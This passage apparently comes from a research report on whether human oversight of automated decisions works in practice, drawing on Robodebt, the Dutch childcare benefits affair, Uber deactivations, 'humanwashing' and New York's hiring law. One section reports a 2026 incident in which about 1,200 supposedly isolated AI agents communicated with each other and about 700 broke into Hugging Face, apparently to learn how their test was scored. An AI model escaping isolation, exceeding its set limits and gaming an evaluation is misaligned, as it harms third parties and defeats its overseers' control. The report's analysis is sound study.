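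There is less evidence that they expected cost pressure to weaken oversight. Malin and colleagues draw this conclusion from one participant's remark that an organisation is "probably missing out by having a human overlook it". The remark doesn't mention cost, and "overlook" could mean either check or miss. Another participant saw an advantage in automation, saying that a computer would probably be more objective than a person at selecting staff.

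### Robodebt

Australia's programme to recover welfare overpayments, popularly known as Robodebt, provides much stronger evidence on cost, because officials wrote down how many cases they could afford to check by hand. It ran in several versions from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, but the questions about oversight are the same.

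Australia's welfare department had long compared the income people declared with their tax records, which turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) explains that staff investigated only about 20,000 of the riskiest because manual checks cost too much. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. For 2016–17, the department planned about 783,000 interventions, roughly 39 times the number staff had been investigating each year.

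To reach that number, the department removed much of the human work. According to text from the later Royal Commission, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, officers had previously examined the file and used legal powers to question employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves. If they did not respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing information by averaging the income in their tax records.

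Averaging could produce a false debt. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. If the tax record showed the job lasting all year, the system would spread the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. An officer who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

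Having people do the work would not have been enough to prevent these errors. For the first year, while the department built the online system, staff handled about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, following the same new method that the software would later apply.

#### What staff knew and what the department rewarded

Glenn found that after the online system began, service staff did not always know enough about it to explain a debt. Some people would have saved time and effort if a compliance officer had investigated their case more thoroughly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes, and a process for managers to review and respond to what those staff report. This process would link real-time oversight to systemic oversight.

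However, Karen Harfield, a former general manager in the department, told the Commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). In terms of the four conditions for effective oversight, senior staff had the power to act, but the targets gave them a reason not to.

#### What ended the scheme

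The Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about the welfare agency in January 2017, up from 835 in July 2016. Complaints led the department to make its letters and screens clearer, but the Robodebt scheme continued for almost three more years.

Glenn's investigation also shows how an outside overseer can miss the main problem, because checking that software follows its rules cannot reveal that the rules are unlawful. The investigation examined the system's rules and concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had at the time. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal", a phrase quoted at the start of the government's formal response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

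A legal challenge had more effect than the complaints. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaged income invalid, and the government abandoned the method. The scheme has since cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026), and about 125,000 people are due compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

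The Royal Commission recommended a clear way for people to have automated decisions reviewed, and a body with the power to audit the systems that make them. The government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, but it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditor (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. If savings targets were one of those reasons, a new auditor would have to resist the same pressure as the department's managers.

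### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had selected them.

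Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they lacked epistemic access. An official who did not know that nationality had raised a score could not correct for its effect, and might reasonably have assumed that the score reflected something suspicious in the file.

The officials also worked under severe rules. For years, a parent who made a small mistake or could not prove a small payment might have to repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Officials who spotted an innocent mistake had little discretion to treat it as innocent. According to Amnesty, the authority also had to show that its anti-fraud work brought in enough money to justify the cost, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible.

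Parents, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair over several years. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court stopped supporting the all-or-nothing rule. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. That December, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The report also criticised parliament and the courts, which were supposed to oversee the tax authority.

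Ethical concern and compliance are especially hard to separate here. The discrimination angered the public, and because it was also illegal, courts and regulators could act.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

A company can also use nominal review as a defence. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that Article 22 of the GDPR applied because the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that employees in a specialist team had investigated the cases before deciding.

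An Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the city's court of appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown otherwise. Uber therefore had to tell the drivers more about how it reached the decisions.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same company's review process, which shows how much the outcome depends on the evidence a court demands. The appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed, and the existence of a review team was not enough. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each case, what they opened and how often they disagreed with the software would have been useful evidence for either side.

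| Case | What reviewers could see | What they could change | What the organisation rewarded | What brought about change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tax and benefit records, often without payslips | A debt, if the recipient supplied new evidence | More interventions | A court case over legality |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A high risk score without the reasons | The result of a review, within severe repayment rules | Money recovered | Courts, a regulator and parliament, over legality and discrimination |
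| Uber | Signs of fraud detected by software | In principle, whether to close the account | Not an issue that decided the case | A court case under data protection law |

In each case, people outside the organisation used the law to force the change. This supports the argument that compliance concerns drive human control, but the relevant laws already existed when the harmful decisions were being made, and the organisations changed only when someone enforced those laws. The changes also did not always strengthen human review. Australia stopped using a method of calculation, and the Uber ruling gave drivers information but did not give reviewers more time or authority.

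### Decoupling and "humanwashing"

Organisations sometimes adopt a formal structure that outsiders expect but carry on working as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), and researchers call it decoupling. A bank decouples its oversight if it appoints a loan officer to satisfy a regulator, then gives the officer 300 files a day and a bonus for each one closed. The bank can show the regulator a job description, a training certificate and a signature on every file, but its loan decisions have not changed.

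Decoupling can happen without bad faith, for example when a compliance team designs a serious review process and another department then cuts the staff meant to carry it out. Heavy workloads had a similar effect at the Polish job centres.

It would also mislead researchers, because surveys taken before and after the appointment would show an increase in human control at the bank. To detect decoupling, they would have to compare the formal changes with behaviour, such as minutes spent on each file, and with the share of planted errors caught. If only the formal measures improve, the new reviewer has probably changed little.

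*Humanwashing* criticises the language that makes decoupling easy to hide. Its title compares vague claims about human involvement with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It traces part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". When a colleague keeps someone in the loop, that person receives information and usually need not act. In a control loop, such as the one between an operator and a remote robot, instructions sent back to the machine change what it does. A company that says it has a human in the loop may mean only that a person receives information, while customers assume that the person can change what the system does.

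*Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether any evidence supports the claim of human oversight. According to the paper, the label is likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. This test is useful but may be too strict when errors are rare, because someone overseeing a reliable system could have no visible effect for a year and still stop a serious failure the next. The paper is an argument about language and policy, and does not measure how many organisations make misleading claims.

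### New York City's hiring law

*Humanwashing* argues that when a law excludes systems in which a human plays a role, companies have an incentive to say that a human is involved without giving details.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a good test of this argument. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgment.

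Suppose two employers buy the same software, which gives women lower scores. One rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it must commission a bias audit. The other tells recruiters to give the score the same weight as the CV and the interview, so it needs no audit. If its recruiters still reject nearly everyone who scores below 60, women are no better off there, and that employer has not had the software tested for bias.

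An employer may also save money by changing its written procedure but not its practice. If an audit would cost $40,000 and a new procedure $5,000, the employer saves $35,000. If the city has a 5% chance of discovering the real practice, the penalty would have to exceed $700,000 for the employer to expect a net loss.

Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low counts are consistent with many employers using human discretion to avoid the law, but some of the 391 probably used no such tool, and some may have ignored the law. Others may really have given their recruiters more say, in which case the law increased human control. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider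 cannot tell these cases apart.

An auditor with access to employers' records could check whether recruiters had gained influence over hiring decisions. If an employer's written procedure gave the score less weight after July 2023, but recruiters rejected the same share of low-scoring applicants as before, the change probably had no effect in practice. If that share fell, and recruiters could explain their exceptions, they had probably gained some influence.

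If a law covers a system whether or not a person reviews its output, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk uses, employers gain nothing by exaggerating the reviewer's role. But they also lose a reason to involve people more, so such a law has to set its own requirements for the reviewer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the best-known recent security incident, AI agents acted outside the limits their developer had set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be learning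 how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Members of the US Congress have proposed new controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026.

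The incident therefore came before louder demands for control, as the driver argument predicts. Showing that the incident caused them is harder, because politicians and researchers had called for outside evaluators and developer liability long before July. The lawsuit and the draft bill concern safeguards, outside evaluation and liability, which belong mostly to systemic and compliance oversight. This differs from the control that a loan officer exercises, since one person could not have approved every action by hundreds of agents working together.

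Anthropic made automated checks the default in its coding agent the month after the break-in, so a researcher who counted only human approvals might record a fall in control.

### What selected cases can prove

A single case can disprove a general claim. The Dutch affair shows that human review does not always protect people from a discriminatory model, and Robodebt's first year shows that people who apply a bad rule by hand can reproduce its errors. Cases can also show how something happened. Harfield's testimony connects budget targets to managers' resistance, a link that no survey or override log in this field has recorded.

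But scandals cannot show how common nominal oversight is, because organisations whose reviewers catch errors do not attract inquiries. They can also mislead readers about which arrangements are risky. Suppose 800 agencies keep human reviewers and 2% of them have a scandal, while 200 agencies remove their reviewers and 5% have one. That makes 16 scandals at agencies with reviewers and 10 at agencies without. Someone who read only the inquiry reports might conclude that reviewers make scandals more likely, although agencies without reviewers had scandals at more than twice the rate.

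Interview participants are also a selected group. Bosch and colleagues, and McCormack and colleagues, recruited partly or wholly through their own professional networks, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about trustworthy AI may care about it more than their colleagues. The number of participants who gave a reason is therefore a poor estimate of how common that reason is. Interviews are better for finding reasons that a questionnaire would have left out, such as the hotel company's concern for its brand.

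Researchers could learn more by comparing a scandal with a similar case that went well. Many governments match tax and benefit records, for example, and some presumably still have an officer check the payslips before raising a debt. Comparing those programmes with Robodebt, including their targets, caseloads and rates of overturned debts, would help show whether the officer, the targets or the law made the difference.
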